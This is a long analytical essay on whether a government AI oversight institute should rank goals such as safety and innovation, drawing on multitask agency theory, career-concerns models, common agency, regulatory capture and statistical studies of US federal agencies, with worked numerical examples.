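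Holmstrom and Milgrom's other results support two different remedies, dropping a goal and dividing the goals between teams. A principal who cannot reward a task can still encourage it by removing the tasks that compete with it. A principal with two identical workers and many small tasks should make only one worker responsible for each task and give one worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure. The institute could then set targets for a reporting team without drawing effort away from searching, which a separate team would do on flat pay. The result on dividing tasks assumes that the principal can group tasks freely and that doing one task does not make another easier. Both assumptions are doubtful for an evaluator, because a report writer can trade care for speed within a single report, and people who write up known flaws may learn where to look for new ones.

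### Biber's application to public agencies

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the multitask model to US federal agencies, with Congress as the main principal. Congress can change an agency's budget or jurisdiction, or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, although it doesn't pay the agency per result. The president can block the agency's proposals and dismiss its political appointees. The agency therefore has a reason to concentrate on goals where it can demonstrate success. Biber predicts that it will do too much for goals that are easy to measure and too little for goals that are hard to measure and conflict with them. The problem is smaller when two goals support each other, because work on one also advances the other.

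In Biber's account, this distortion can occur without capture or laziness, even in an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants, if Congress is unsure that the agency shares its goals and so monitors and rewards results. If an AI institute issued many routine reports and found few new hazards, a critic could not conclude from that alone that developers had influenced it.

Agencies may try to solve the problem themselves by finding ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber doubts that they will often succeed. Some goals are hard to measure. Rare animals, for example, are difficult to count because there are few of them and they tend to hide. An agency's history and its staff's professional outlook can also discourage it from measuring anything outside its traditional mission.

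Even when an agency's goals are ranked, officials must still decide how far to pursue the lower-ranked one. The US National Park Service must conserve the parks and provide for visitors' enjoyment, and Congress gave conservation priority by requiring the service to leave the parks "unimpaired". The service still has to decide how many roads and hotels a park can have before they impair it. A similar rule for wildlife refuges permits only recreation that, in the professional judgement of the agency's director, does not materially interfere with conservation.

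The remedies that Biber compares change who makes the decision, or who supplies information about the neglected goal:

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Take the decision back | Congress or the president settles the trade-off | It uses up the time that delegation was meant to save |
| Split the agency | Separate bodies pursue the conflicting goals | The goals are often too closely connected to separate |
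| Require better measurement | The agency must develop information about the neglected goal | Staff may resist a change to their mission |
| Use another agency as a lobbyist | A second agency comments on the first one's decisions | The first agency can ignore the comments |
| Use another agency as a regulator | A second agency can block decisions that fail a minimum standard | Disputes and lawsuits are costly |

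The last remedy resembles a goal with a floor, except that a different body enforces the floor. Biber's example is the Endangered Species Act, under which federal agencies must consult the wildlife service to ensure their projects do not drive a species to extinction. Similarly, an AI institute could promote the industry if another body could veto releases that were too dangerous. The veto would give the institute a strong reason to measure danger better, though disputes between the two bodies might delay many harmless releases.

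### What observers infer about officials

Civil servants rarely earn bonuses large enough to matter, and many care more about their next job. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, uses an earlier model by Holmstrom to explain how this motivates them. An official's result, *x*, is the sum of talent, *θ*, and effort, *e*. Observers such as ministers, voters and future employers see only the result, and officials don't know their own talent either. Observers estimate how much effort a sensible person in that job would make and attribute the rest of the result to talent. If they expect an effort of 10 and see a result of 13, they infer a talent of 3. If the official raises effort from 10 to 11, the result is 14 and they infer a talent of 4.

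This gives every official a reason to work harder. Observers expect the extra effort, so it doesn't mislead them, but an official who works less than expected looks less talented than they are. Officials therefore work until the burden of a little more effort equals the value they now place on the better future reputation it would bring.

Tirole then changes one assumption, drawing on joint research with Mathias Dewatripont. Talent now multiplies effort (*x* = *θ* × *e*), because a result often reveals talent only if the official has worked for it. Two patterns of behaviour can then sustain themselves. If observers ignore a task, the official has no reason to work on it, the result reveals nothing about talent, and observers are right to ignore it. If observers instead expect an effort of 10, they divide the result by 10, so a result of 30 implies a talent of 3. An official who cut effort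 to 5 would get a result of 15 and appear only half as talented.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two goals. Officials work on whatever observers watch, which may not be what society needs most. Tirole compares them to students who neglect Latin because universities select on mathematics. Officials may not divide their effort even if the law gives them both goals. If an official without talent fails at everything, one success is enough to prove talent, so a talented official does best to put all their effort into one goal. Officials have a reason to pursue both only if observers need to see both succeed. In another of Tirole's examples, officials can divide their effort evenly, but not if they have even a slight private preference for one of the tasks.

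Incentives are weaker still when observers do not know which goal an official chose, which Tirole calls a fuzzy mission. Suppose that a director at the AI institute works either on searching or on reports, with equal probability, and that observers look only at the search results. If they knew that the director was searching, they would estimate the director's talent at 8 after a good result and 2 after a bad one. If they knew that the director was writing reports, they would ignore the search results and keep their estimate at the average, 5. When they don't know, they might put the chance that the director was searching at two in three after a good search result and two in five after a bad one. Their estimates of talent are then 7 and 3.8. The gap between the estimates has shrunk from 6 points to 3.2, so the director has less to gain from working hard.

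Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) develop this argument for government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. They find that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise. Pursuing several missions weakens those incentives, and they weaken further when outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing. As a result, agencies with several missions receive less autonomy.

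These results give a priority statement its most direct theoretical support, because observers can learn from it which outcomes to judge. Tirole suggests that a law, a constitution or a forceful leader can create the shared expectation that makes officials take a mission seriously. The US Social Security Administration, for instance, has the clear goal of paying benefits accurately and on time, and it seems to work well. But officials also respond to other influences. At the US Federal Trade Commission, lawyers tend to emphasise the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because they want to impress different future employers. An AI institute that hired mainly security researchers might likewise favour the findings that other security researchers admire, whatever goal its mandate ranked first.

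A clear mission may also lead officials to do little for any goal outside it. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that diplomats take little interest in the security of their embassies. Similarly, staff at a body with a primary and a secondary goal may put almost no effort into the secondary one unless someone whose opinion matters to them is watching it.

In *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions*, Nikolova (2004) finds in a model with two tasks that more precise information about results can distort effort and harm the principal. Officials may also object to clear missions. In Tirole's model, officials who don't know their own talent are better off without a clear mission, because they then have no expectations to live up to. Tirole conjectures that talented officials who know their ability may welcome the chance to prove it.

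### Weights chosen before and after a decision

Tirole points out that a formula with explicit weights on all of an agency's goals would in principle be as usable as profit for judging the agency's performance. In practice, many goals are hard to measure, and the right weights depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency must reduce pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and what is reasonable varies with the available technology and the level of unemployment.

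An invented decision shows why the timing of weights matters. An institute must recommend that a developer release a model, release it with conditions or delay it. The staff score each option from 0 to 10 on four goals:

| Option | Risk reduction | Innovation | Fairness | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Conditional release | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Delay | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

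For example, if innovation has a weight of 0.7 and each other goal has a weight of 0.1, the weighted total for release is 0.3 + 6.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 7.7.

| Weights | Release | Conditional release | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each goal | 5.75 | 6.25 | 5.25 | Conditional release |
| 0.7 on innovation, 0.1 on each other goal | 7.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 | Release |
| 0.7 on risk reduction, 0.1 on each other goal | 4.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 | Delay |

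If the institute chooses its weights after seeing the scores, it can defend any of the three decisions without using extreme weights. With the remaining weight spread evenly over the other goals, release scores highest once innovation has a weight above 0.4, and delay scores highest once risk reduction has a weight above 0.5. A parliamentary committee would find it hard to call either figure unreasonable. If the institute had published its weights a year earlier, the committee could check the arithmetic and see at once whether the recommendation followed from it.

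Other forms of priority statement give different answers to the same case. A strict ranking with risk reduction first leads to delay. If the institute sets a floor of 6 for risk reduction and then maximizes innovation, it recommends conditional release. If it excludes innovation and weights the other three goals equally, conditional release and delay tie at 6.

Fixing the weights still leaves the scores open to manipulation. Suppose the weights are equal and an official wants the model released. The official can make release win, 6.25 to 6, by raising its risk score from 3 to 5 and lowering the fairness score for conditional release from 6 to 5. The more weight a goal has, the greater the temptation to distort its score. A one-point change in the risk score moves the total by 0.25 under equal weights but by 0.7 when risk reduction has a weight of 0.7. If an institute announces that risk comes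 first, developers therefore have more reason to dispute its risk assessments.

Officials can manipulate the timing of a measurement as well as its content. Acemoglu cites research by Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke on job training centres whose funding depended on results. The centres could choose when to report that a trainee had finished, so they reported good outcomes at once and held back bad ones, hoping they would improve. An AI institute with fixed weights could keep retesting a model until it got the score it wanted. Published weights are a much better check if the institute also publishes its scoring rules and test dates, and different people score the options and make the recommendation.

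### Several masters

Someone must have the authority to set published weights, but many agencies answer to several people who would choose different ones. Economists call this common agency, where several principals each use their own rewards and penalties to try to influence one agent. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) give the example of tax policy, where state and federal governments may want different balances between equity and efficiency. They argue that the principals could benefit from acting together.

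Suppose a technology ministry wants the institute to issue reports that help companies sell their products, while a security ministry wants it to search for hazards. Each ministry adds £3,000 to the institute's budget for every day spent on its own goal and removes £2,000 for every day spent on the other. A day on either task earns the institute only £1,000, because each ministry's penalty offsets most of the other's reward. If the technology ministry raises its reward to £4,000, a day on reports earns £2,000 and a day of searching still earns £1,000. Staff who find both tasks equally tiring would move to reports until the security ministry responded. A single ministry that wanted both tasks could have offered £3,000 for each.

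Several principals who agree on every goal can still supervise an agency too little, because each may leave the others to pay for audits.

These problems can sometimes be avoided. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, in *Common Agency and Coordination*, prove that competing principals can lead an agent to an efficient decision if everyone has complete information and each principal's offers truthfully reflect what the outcomes are worth to that principal. Complete information is a demanding condition for AI oversight, where the institute usually knows more about a model than the ministries do. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes making monitoring conditional so that the principals coordinate their incentives and the agent no longer sees the tasks as competing. This works only if the agent's dislike of risk falls fast enough as its wealth rises.

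Tirole suggests that governments may even gain from giving ministries conflicting goals. A ministry that sponsors a state enterprise tends to keep funding a project after costs overrun, because the money already spent can't be recovered and finishing looks worthwhile. The managers expect this and have little reason to control costs. They have more reason to if a large deficit transfers control to a finance ministry that cares only about the budget. A government could use the same design for AI by letting a technology ministry supervise an institute in ordinary times and transferring control to a security ministry once tests found a severe hazard. The transfer rule would be a kind of priority statement, since it would set in advance when security takes precedence.

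Common agency theory is relevant to who should issue a ranking, although it does not directly address ranking or splitting. If one ministry publishes a priority statement and the other keeps rewarding its own goal, the institute still faces conflicting pressures. If both ministries agreed on the statement, that would be a form of the cooperation that Bernheim and Whinston recommend.

### Dividing regulators to make collusion harder

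Models of capture usually start from differences in what people know. In Tirole's work with Jean-Jacques Laffont, officials know more than the politicians who supervise them, and an interest group may try to persuade the officials to hide what they know. The group has influence only when it gains from their silence. Suppose that a polluting project can go ahead only if an agency shows that it is profitable enough. Environmentalists would want the agency to hide evidence that it is. They would have no reason to want that evidence hidden if the project reduced pollution. By the same logic, a developer has a reason to pressure an institute that tests its system only if the institute has found a hazard.

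One response is to leave officials less discretion. Many governments require procurement officers to rank price above quality, because price is easier to check, or to justify in detail any choice of a more expensive bidder. Tirole presents both rules as protections against favouritism. Outsiders may affect how well a narrow mandate works. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) compare two pricing mandates for a regulator that may side with industry, where watchdog groups can object at a hearing. In their model, the better mandate depends on how much damage collusion would do and how effective the watchdogs are.

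Laffont and Martimort (1999) show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can reduce each regulator's discretion and make capture harder.

In an invented example, a model has two serious flaws, and the developer would gain £10 million if both stayed hidden and the launch went ahead on time. If one flaw becomes public, the launch slips anyway, and hiding the other is worth only £2 million. A single corrupt institute that has found both flaws can demand up to £10 million for its silence. If two institutes have found one flaw each, neither knows what the other has found or will publish, so an institute that wants to be sure the developer will accept its offer can ask for no more than £2 million. A government could keep both institutes honest by paying each slightly more than £2 million to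 disclose what it found, whereas it would have to pay the single institute more than £10 million.

The figures are deliberately crude. No ministry would pay such rewards in cash, and pressure on an evaluator is more likely to involve access to models, future jobs or political favour than bribes. The argument still applies to those pressures, because a developer gains less from influencing a body that holds only half of the evidence.

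Laffont and Martimort's result holds only if regulators restrict themselves to offers the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. A regulator willing to risk refusal might ask for more. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that dividing powers between two regulators reduces the profit a company can make from its private information but makes the allocation of resources less efficient.

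### When one agency does better than two

The arguments for splitting an agency give little weight to the coordination lost when agencies work separately. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan 2017) focuses on this loss. In its model, ambiguous priorities do harm even when the agency and its overseers want the same things. But two goals can conflict even when the work they require overlaps, and giving them to separate agencies then makes that work harder to coordinate.

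Hypothetical values for the institute that used one prompting method to find both a cyber hazard and a bias in job rankings illustrate the trade-off. The two findings together would be worth 10 if its staff shared the method and knew which goal came first. Unclear priorities reduce the value from 10 to 7. Splitting the institute would remove the ambiguity but reduce the value from 10 to 5, because each new body would have to discover the method for itself. The government should therefore keep one institute despite its unclear priorities. If splitting reduced the value by only 2, it would be the better choice. Carrigan also finds that coordination matters more in exactly the conditions where ambiguity does more damage.

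In *Structured to Fail*, the dissertation that contains an early version of the model, Carrigan (2012) considers a compromise in which an agency keeps both missions but separates the staff who pursue them. This helps the agency manage the ambiguity, but it reduces the close contact between staff that made combining the missions worthwhile. The dissertation's regressions confirm that regulators with other major tasks tend to perform worse, but this does not establish that splitting up those regulators would help.

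Carrigan compares combining goals in one agency with separating them. A third option is to keep the goals together and rank them. In the example, ranking could recover some of the 3 points lost to ambiguity while keeping the 5 gained from coordination. An AI institute whose tests serve several goals therefore has reason to consider a priority statement before a reorganisation.

The 2017 paper also describes how making an agency less certain can improve its performance when it is misinformed about which goal politicians value more. An institute that wrongly believes innovation comes first might spend all 100 staff-days helping companies, whereas one that is unsure might spend 50 on safety. An accurate priority statement would correct the mistake directly. But because the main dangers in AI change within months, a fixed statement could leave staff confidently pursuing an outdated goal.

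## Arguments for leaving goals unranked

Lawyers, political scientists and economists have given serious reasons for leaving an agency's goals unranked. Some are objections only to strict rankings, but others, if sound, would also rule against any other priority fixed in advance, including a floor or a set of weights.

### Agreement among opponents

Leaving goals unranked can win enough votes to create an agency when any ranking would fail. Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators would vote for an AI institute unless the law ranked innovation above safety, 35 would vote for it unless the law ranked safety above innovation, and 25 oppose any institute. A law that ranks safety first would get 40 votes and one that ranks innovation first would get 35, so both would fail. A law that lists both goals without ranking them would pass with 75.

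Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls such bargains incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept a common text without agreeing on the theory behind it or on what it requires in particular cases. He argues that large regulatory agencies have often been possible only because legislators settled for words such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". Officials who took no part in the bargain then have to decide what the words mean. Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, point out that such wording also appeals to politicians because legislators with opposing views can each claim to have won.

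Leaving goals unranked may also keep parties that lose a dispute from turning against the institute. Sunstein observes that when judges avoid grand theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and may win another time. By the same reasoning, a party that lost the debate over a statutory ranking would expect to lose every later conflict too, and might try to abolish the institute when it returned to power.

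But Sunstein mainly defends agreement on particulars, where judges with clashing theories agree on who should win a dispute. In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007), he treats agreement on abstract formulas as crucial to making a constitution and agreement on particular practices as crucial to living under one. An oversight body could likewise start with agreement on abstract goals and move to agreement on particular practices. Legislators who will never agree on whether safety outranks innovation may all agree that an institute should not publish a working method for attacking a water plant. That rule would state a priority for one kind of decision, as the later articles of the EU's AI Act do.

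*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy. It proposes that people worried about present harms, such as discrimination, and people worried about the long-term dangers of advanced AI should support the same policies for different reasons. It recommends this only as a stopgap, when the disagreement is intractable and action is urgent. The risk is that the two groups agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which the paper calls a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because the phrase hides their disagreement without producing any concrete policy. An unranked list of goals has some of the same weakness, but agreeing on one at least produces an institute that can run tests.

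The need for compromise is a good reason to found an oversight body with unranked goals if the alternative is no body. It is a weaker reason to leave the goals unranked permanently, because a minister or the body itself can publish a priority later without reassembling the original majority, though at some risk of losing the support of those who voted for the other goal.

### Tiny gains in safety

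Strict rankings can give absurd results. Imagine a model with a yearly risk of one in a million of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. A new safeguard would cut the risk from 1.00 to 0.99 in a million, but it would also make the model less useful, at a cost to its users of £1 billion a year. The expected number of lives saved each year is:

(1.00 − 0.99) × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 0.00001

The safeguard would prevent one accident every 100 million years on average, at a cost of £100 trillion for each life saved, which is roughly the world's annual output. An institute that strictly ranks risk reduction first would still have to demand the safeguard, whatever the cost.

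A defender of strict rankings might treat very small differences in risk as ties. This creates a new problem. Say that a gap of up to 0.05 in a million counts as a tie, and that the developer could release any one of three versions:

| Version | Yearly risk, per million | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | £1 billion |
| B | 1.04 | £2 billion |
| C | 1.08 | £3 billion |

B beats A, because they tie on risk and B is more useful. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A is safer by 0.08. No option is therefore best under the rule, and officials can get any result they like by choosing the order of comparison. If they compare A with B and then the winner with C, they end up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

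A floor avoids both problems. If the institute accepts any risk up to 1.05 in a million and then maximises benefits, it chooses B, whatever order it compares the options in. It also has no reason to demand the £1 billion safeguard, since a risk of 1.00 in a million is already acceptable. The absurdity remains only near the limit, where the institute rejects C for exceeding it by 0.03 in a million, although C offers another £1 billion a year.

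The result then depends largely on who sets the floor, because a limit of 1.02 selects A, 1.05 selects B and 1.10 selects C. That choice is political, so it belongs with legislators or ministers. They would have to revisit it as models changed, and each revision would give developers another chance to lobby. No test can measure an AI risk as small as one in a million, so a practical floor would probably describe a capability instead, such as giving an untrained person usable help with a weapon. Someone would still have to decide what counts as usable. Despite these difficulties, the calculation rules out only strict rankings.

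### Values that officials learn from cases

Setting a floor for safety requires deciding in advance how much safety is enough. The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that administrators can do this for complex problems. In his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, he argued that people discover how much they value one goal against another by comparing actual policies that offer a little more of one and a little less of the other. An official who can't say how much safety a gain in fairness is worth may still be able to choose between two options by comparing their test reports.

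Sunstein reaches a similar view from philosophy. In the 1994 lectures he argues that people value things in different ways, not just by different amounts, so putting them all on one scale distorts them. His best example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by seriousness. The commissioners disagreed about the order, and ranking could have pushed sentences ever higher, because some commissioners would insist that the crime under discussion was worse than those already ranked. Others wanted sentences that deterred enough crime to justify their cost, but no evidence linked small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences, giving specific reasons where it departed from them.

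The commissioners' experience is good evidence that a group of experts may be unable to rank values in the abstract, but it is not evidence against fixing rules in advance, because the commission did publish rules that anyone could compare with a later sentence. The commission also had a long record of past sentences to draw on, whereas the oldest AI safety institutes date from 2023. Sunstein concedes that the old sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice. An AI institute's past practice could instead favor developers, if its staff formed their habits while they needed developers' goodwill to get access to models.

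Some British regulators already have a duty to explain conflicts between their goals. Such a duty suits officials who learn from cases, because it makes them publish what they have learned. Suppose an institute withholds an attack method because potential victims cannot protect themselves until the developer repairs the model. A year later it publishes a method that exposes biased rankings, because employers can stop using the tool at once. Readers can infer a rule from the two explanations. If the institute then withholds a method whose victims could easily protect themselves, it has to show how the new case differs or admit it has changed its mind.

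Sunstein thinks judges should reason this way, by analogy from firm judgements to harder cases. He also warns that everyone may agree on an analogy that is wrong. An oversight body faces the further danger that a developer might influence the first few decisions, which would then serve as precedents for the rest. The duty suits values that are hard to compare better than a ranking does, but it gives staff less to point to when someone presses them for a particular result.

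Values are not always hard to compare. Someone who cannot place fairness and safety on one scale can still decide in advance that preventing a mass poisoning matters more than publishing a fuller table of bias results.

### Safety standards that also help developers

If safety and innovation seldom conflicted, nobody would need to rank them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to work out when safety standards leave AI firms better off. One firm, the creator, builds a general-purpose system and brings it to a safety level of *b*₀. Another firm, the specialist, adapts the system for a particular use and brings it to a final level of *b*₁. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the firms share it. Each firm's costs are the square of the safety it adds, so each further step costs more than the last.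 In a simple case with an even split, the profits are:

creator's profit = ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

specialist's profit = ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. A regulator can set a minimum for either firm or both:

| Minimum standard | Creator's level | Final level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
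|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The weak standard makes the product less safe than it would have been without regulation. Since the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever the creator does, the creator stops spending on safety and leaves all the work to the specialist. The specialist makes almost no profit but still does slightly better than by leaving the market. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over how to split the revenue, the final safety level is again 0.49. They prove that, in the version of the model with safety alone, some weak standard aimed only at the specialist will reduce safety however the firms divide the revenue, provided that both get a share.

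The stronger pair of standards doubles safety and raises both firms' profits by a third. The standards let each firm rely on the other to do its part, which a promise could not do. If the creator brought the system to 0.5 without regulation, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, and the creator's profit would fall to 0.125.

Under the same formulas, the conflict returns when the regulator wants a final safety level above 1. It must then accept lower profits, and its mandate still has to specify how far to go. If it demands 0.75 from the creator and 1.5 from the specialist, each firm's profit falls back to 0.1875, and at 1 and 2 it falls to zero. The model also assumes that safety earns revenue. Hospitals may well pay more for a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have little reason to pay for protecting a water plant in another country from people who misuse the same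 system.

Laufer and colleagues also run simulations in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Standards for both firms can then improve both, but the outcome depends on costs. If work on safety makes work on performance cheaper, the firms exceed the required level of safety and improve performance too. As the two kinds of work become more expensive to combine, the firms invest less in performance. Whether the goals conflict therefore depends partly on engineering and may differ from one safeguard to the next.

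*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues, with evidence from practice, that countries don't have to give up safety rules to win a race in AI, and that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Firms that tested products in the supervised sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator reportedly needed 40% less time to reach the market. The median US drug review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992, and the number of approvals rose. IBM reported that it cleared outside data for use 58% faster after adopting common standards for recording where data came from.

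Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, and IBM was reporting on its own programme. The drug figures show that a regulator with clear deadlines and enough staff can work faster, not that its reviews impose no burden. An investor survey that Abiri presents alongside early evidence on AI rules is about digital assets. The record from China is mixed. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a security assessment, but most leading Chinese models cleared a filing process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Abiri also acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, and puts the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, at more than $50 billion a year for banks.

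The evidence makes it plausible that safety and innovation conflict less often than developers claim. At most, this makes a priority statement unnecessary, since an institute whose goals never conflicted would never have to apply its ranking and so would lose nothing by having one.

### One sentence to rewrite

If goals are explicitly ranked, lobbyists can influence many decisions by changing the ranking. If an institute makes 50 decisions a year and each is worth £2 million to developers when it favours innovation, then moving innovation to the top of the ranking could be worth £100 million a year. Lobbyists would need to succeed only once, whereas under an unranked mandate they have to win each decision separately. Safety campaigners have just as much reason to defend the existing ranking, but they usually have less money.

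Politicians and companies can also change an agency's priorities without changing its mandate. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how the design of regulators affects their work, lists budgets, appointments and rule-making procedures among the means of influence. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to industry, as general counsel of the agency that enforces US laws against discrimination at work. The number of lawsuits the agency filed fell almost immediately, and rose just as abruptly when he left. If the change had been made by amending a published ranking, opponents would at least have had a text to contest.

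One comparison in the review suggests that an agency without a settled priority may yield more easily to outside pressure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the Bank of Israel's supervision department each had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. Both came under media and political pressure to do more for customers. The Israeli staff saw the soundness of banks as their basic task and resisted the pressure. The British agency wanted to be a world leader in regulation and favoured neither task, so it put substantial resources into the treatment of customers and neglected the banks' soundness. Carrigan and Poole report that this left Britain more exposed to the crisis than Israel. The two countries differed in many other ways, and the Israeli priority came from the department's view of itself rather than a public text, so the case is better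 evidence for having a priority than for publishing one.

The review gives stronger support to the fear that staff will neglect everything below the top goal. Focus did help the US Forest Service, which used hiring, training and regular transfers to teach its emphasis on timber, and so led rangers across the country to make fairly consistent decisions. But lower-ranked goals "will, by definition, be neglected". The US Food and Drug Administration earned its reputation by concentrating on the approval of new medicines and gave less attention to those already on sale, leaving much of their oversight to lawsuits by patients. The US workplace safety agency spent far more time on accidents than on slow-developing illnesses because accidents are easier to identify, much as multitask theory would predict.

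Carrigan and Poole attribute the first example to the drug agency's own strategy and the second to ease of measurement, not to a ranking in law. Staff with several goals will often neglect some of them, whether or not anyone has published a ranking, but without a published ranking outsiders may take years to notice which goals are neglected. If an agency announces its ranking at the start, legislators know which goals another body should monitor. Both Biber and Carrigan and Poole propose such monitoring as a remedy. For example, legislators could require an AI institute that put security first to share its test results with an equality regulator, which would publish its own findings on bias.

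## Statistical comparisons of agencies

Most statistical studies of US federal agencies find that agencies with unclear or conflicting goals perform worse than others. The evidence about priorities is weaker, partly because researchers have had to infer an agency's priorities from lists of goals, staff surveys and records of its work.

### Counting goals in planning documents

A 1993 law requires US federal agencies to send Congress plans and reports about their goals. *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) used measures that Chun and Rainey had built from these documents for 115 agencies. They measured priority ambiguity by counting goals and targets, on the theory that a longer list gives officials more freedom to choose between goals. They also measured how hard each mission statement was to understand, how much freedom officials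 had in turning general goals into specific instructions (directive ambiguity), and how much freedom they had in judging progress (evaluative ambiguity). An agency scored high on evaluative ambiguity if its performance indicators were subjective or measured its workload instead of its results.

Chun and Rainey compared these scores with answers to a 2000 survey of federal employees, which covered four aspects of performance: managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. They found that agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity did worse on all four. Priority ambiguity was associated with lower ratings for managerial effectiveness but had no significant relationship with the other three.

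For an oversight body, this suggests that a short list of goals matters less than clear instructions and good measures of progress. A priority statement might still help by making instructions clearer. For example, institute staff who know they must never publish a working attack method have less to interpret, however many goals the mandate lists.

The ambiguity scores come from documents and the performance ratings from a survey, so unhappy employees could not have created the link by complaining about both. But the employees were rating their own agencies, and ambiguous goals and low ratings could have a common cause. In a companion paper, Chun and Rainey found that directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity were related to an agency's age, its dependence on government funding, the competing demands on it, the complexity of its problems and whether it was a regulator. Lee's finding that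 political attention is associated with ambiguous priorities raises the same problem. An agency with a hard problem and many critics may acquire more goals and also get worse ratings, even if the goals do no harm. Chun and Rainey controlled for many such differences but could not control for all of them.

In a sample of 25,814 officials, Chun's *The Effects of Goal Ambiguity on Bureaucratic Culture in Public Organizations* found that priority ambiguity was also associated with complaints of more red tape and more centralised decisions. One possible reason is that staff who can't tell which goal comes first have to ask their superiors.

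Research before 2003 was much less favourable to the theory. Jung (2009) reviewed it and found that almost every study had either failed to support the theory or produced unexpected results. Surveys of managers, for example, found no significant difference in goal ambiguity between public agencies and private companies, although scholars had long assumed that public agencies had vaguer goals. Jung, following Chun, attributed this partly to reliance on surveys.

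Jung then examined 767 federal programmes using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), the White House budget office's system for grading nearly all federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. Programmes with vague targets, missing timetables or poor measures of results scored lower. The grading itself may explain part of this link, since a programme with vague targets will struggle to show that it has met them. None of Jung's three measures concerned priorities. A later paper, *Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction*, built a measure of priority ambiguity from PART but compared it with employees' job satisfaction, which is a poor guide to whether an agency serves the public.

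### Regulators with a second job

Carrigan's 2012 dissertation used the same government scores to study multiple-purpose regulators, which are agencies that regulate but also have a major non-regulatory task. Carrigan sorted 144 federal agencies by the types of programme they ran. PART graded each programme's design, planning, management and results, but he used only the results grade, which measured how far a programme had achieved its goals. He averaged these grades for each agency, giving better-funded programmes more weight. The average agency scored 54.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

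| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The 38 multiple-purpose regulators averaged 47.9, compared with 56.9 for the other 106 agencies. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (*p* = 0.017).

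Carrigan then used regressions to estimate the gap between otherwise similar agencies. When he adjusted for funding and political leaning, multiple-purpose regulators scored 9.5 points lower, about a fifth of their average score. The estimate was the same when he compared agencies within the same government department instead of adjusting for political leaning.

Multiple-purpose regulators scored an average of 49.0 for their regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the rest, a difference too small to matter. The scores therefore do not support, as a general rule, the critics' usual argument that such agencies sacrifice regulation to their other task. These averages could conceal agencies that neglected regulation and others that neglected everything else. Even so, because both tasks were going badly, the averages give some reason to doubt that ranking the tasks would rescue regulation at the other's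 expense.

Having several kinds of work doesn't by itself explain the gap either. Carrigan repeated the analysis for agencies that combined other functions, such as research, loans or competitive grants, with different work. In five of six cases, the combination made no significant difference. In the sixth, agencies scored 11 points lower when they combined other work with services that federal employees provided directly to the public.

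### How much clarity explains

Carrigan used large surveys of federal staff from 2006 and 2008 to examine whether unclear goals caused the low scores. He calculated the proportion of each agency's staff who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities." He preferred this to counting goals in documents because ambiguity affects performance through the staff, who may understand a goal that confuses a researcher.

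Staff of multiple-purpose regulators were less likely to agree strongly, by about three percentage points. Agencies with clearer goals in turn had higher scores. Adding clarity to the regressions gave these results:

| Differences allowed for | Gap for multiple-purpose regulators | Effect of ten percentage points more clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and political leaning | −9.5 | Not included |
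| Funding, political leaning and clarity | −8.2 | +4.8 |
| Funding and department | −9.5 | Not included |
| Funding, department and clarity | −9.5 | +0.1 |

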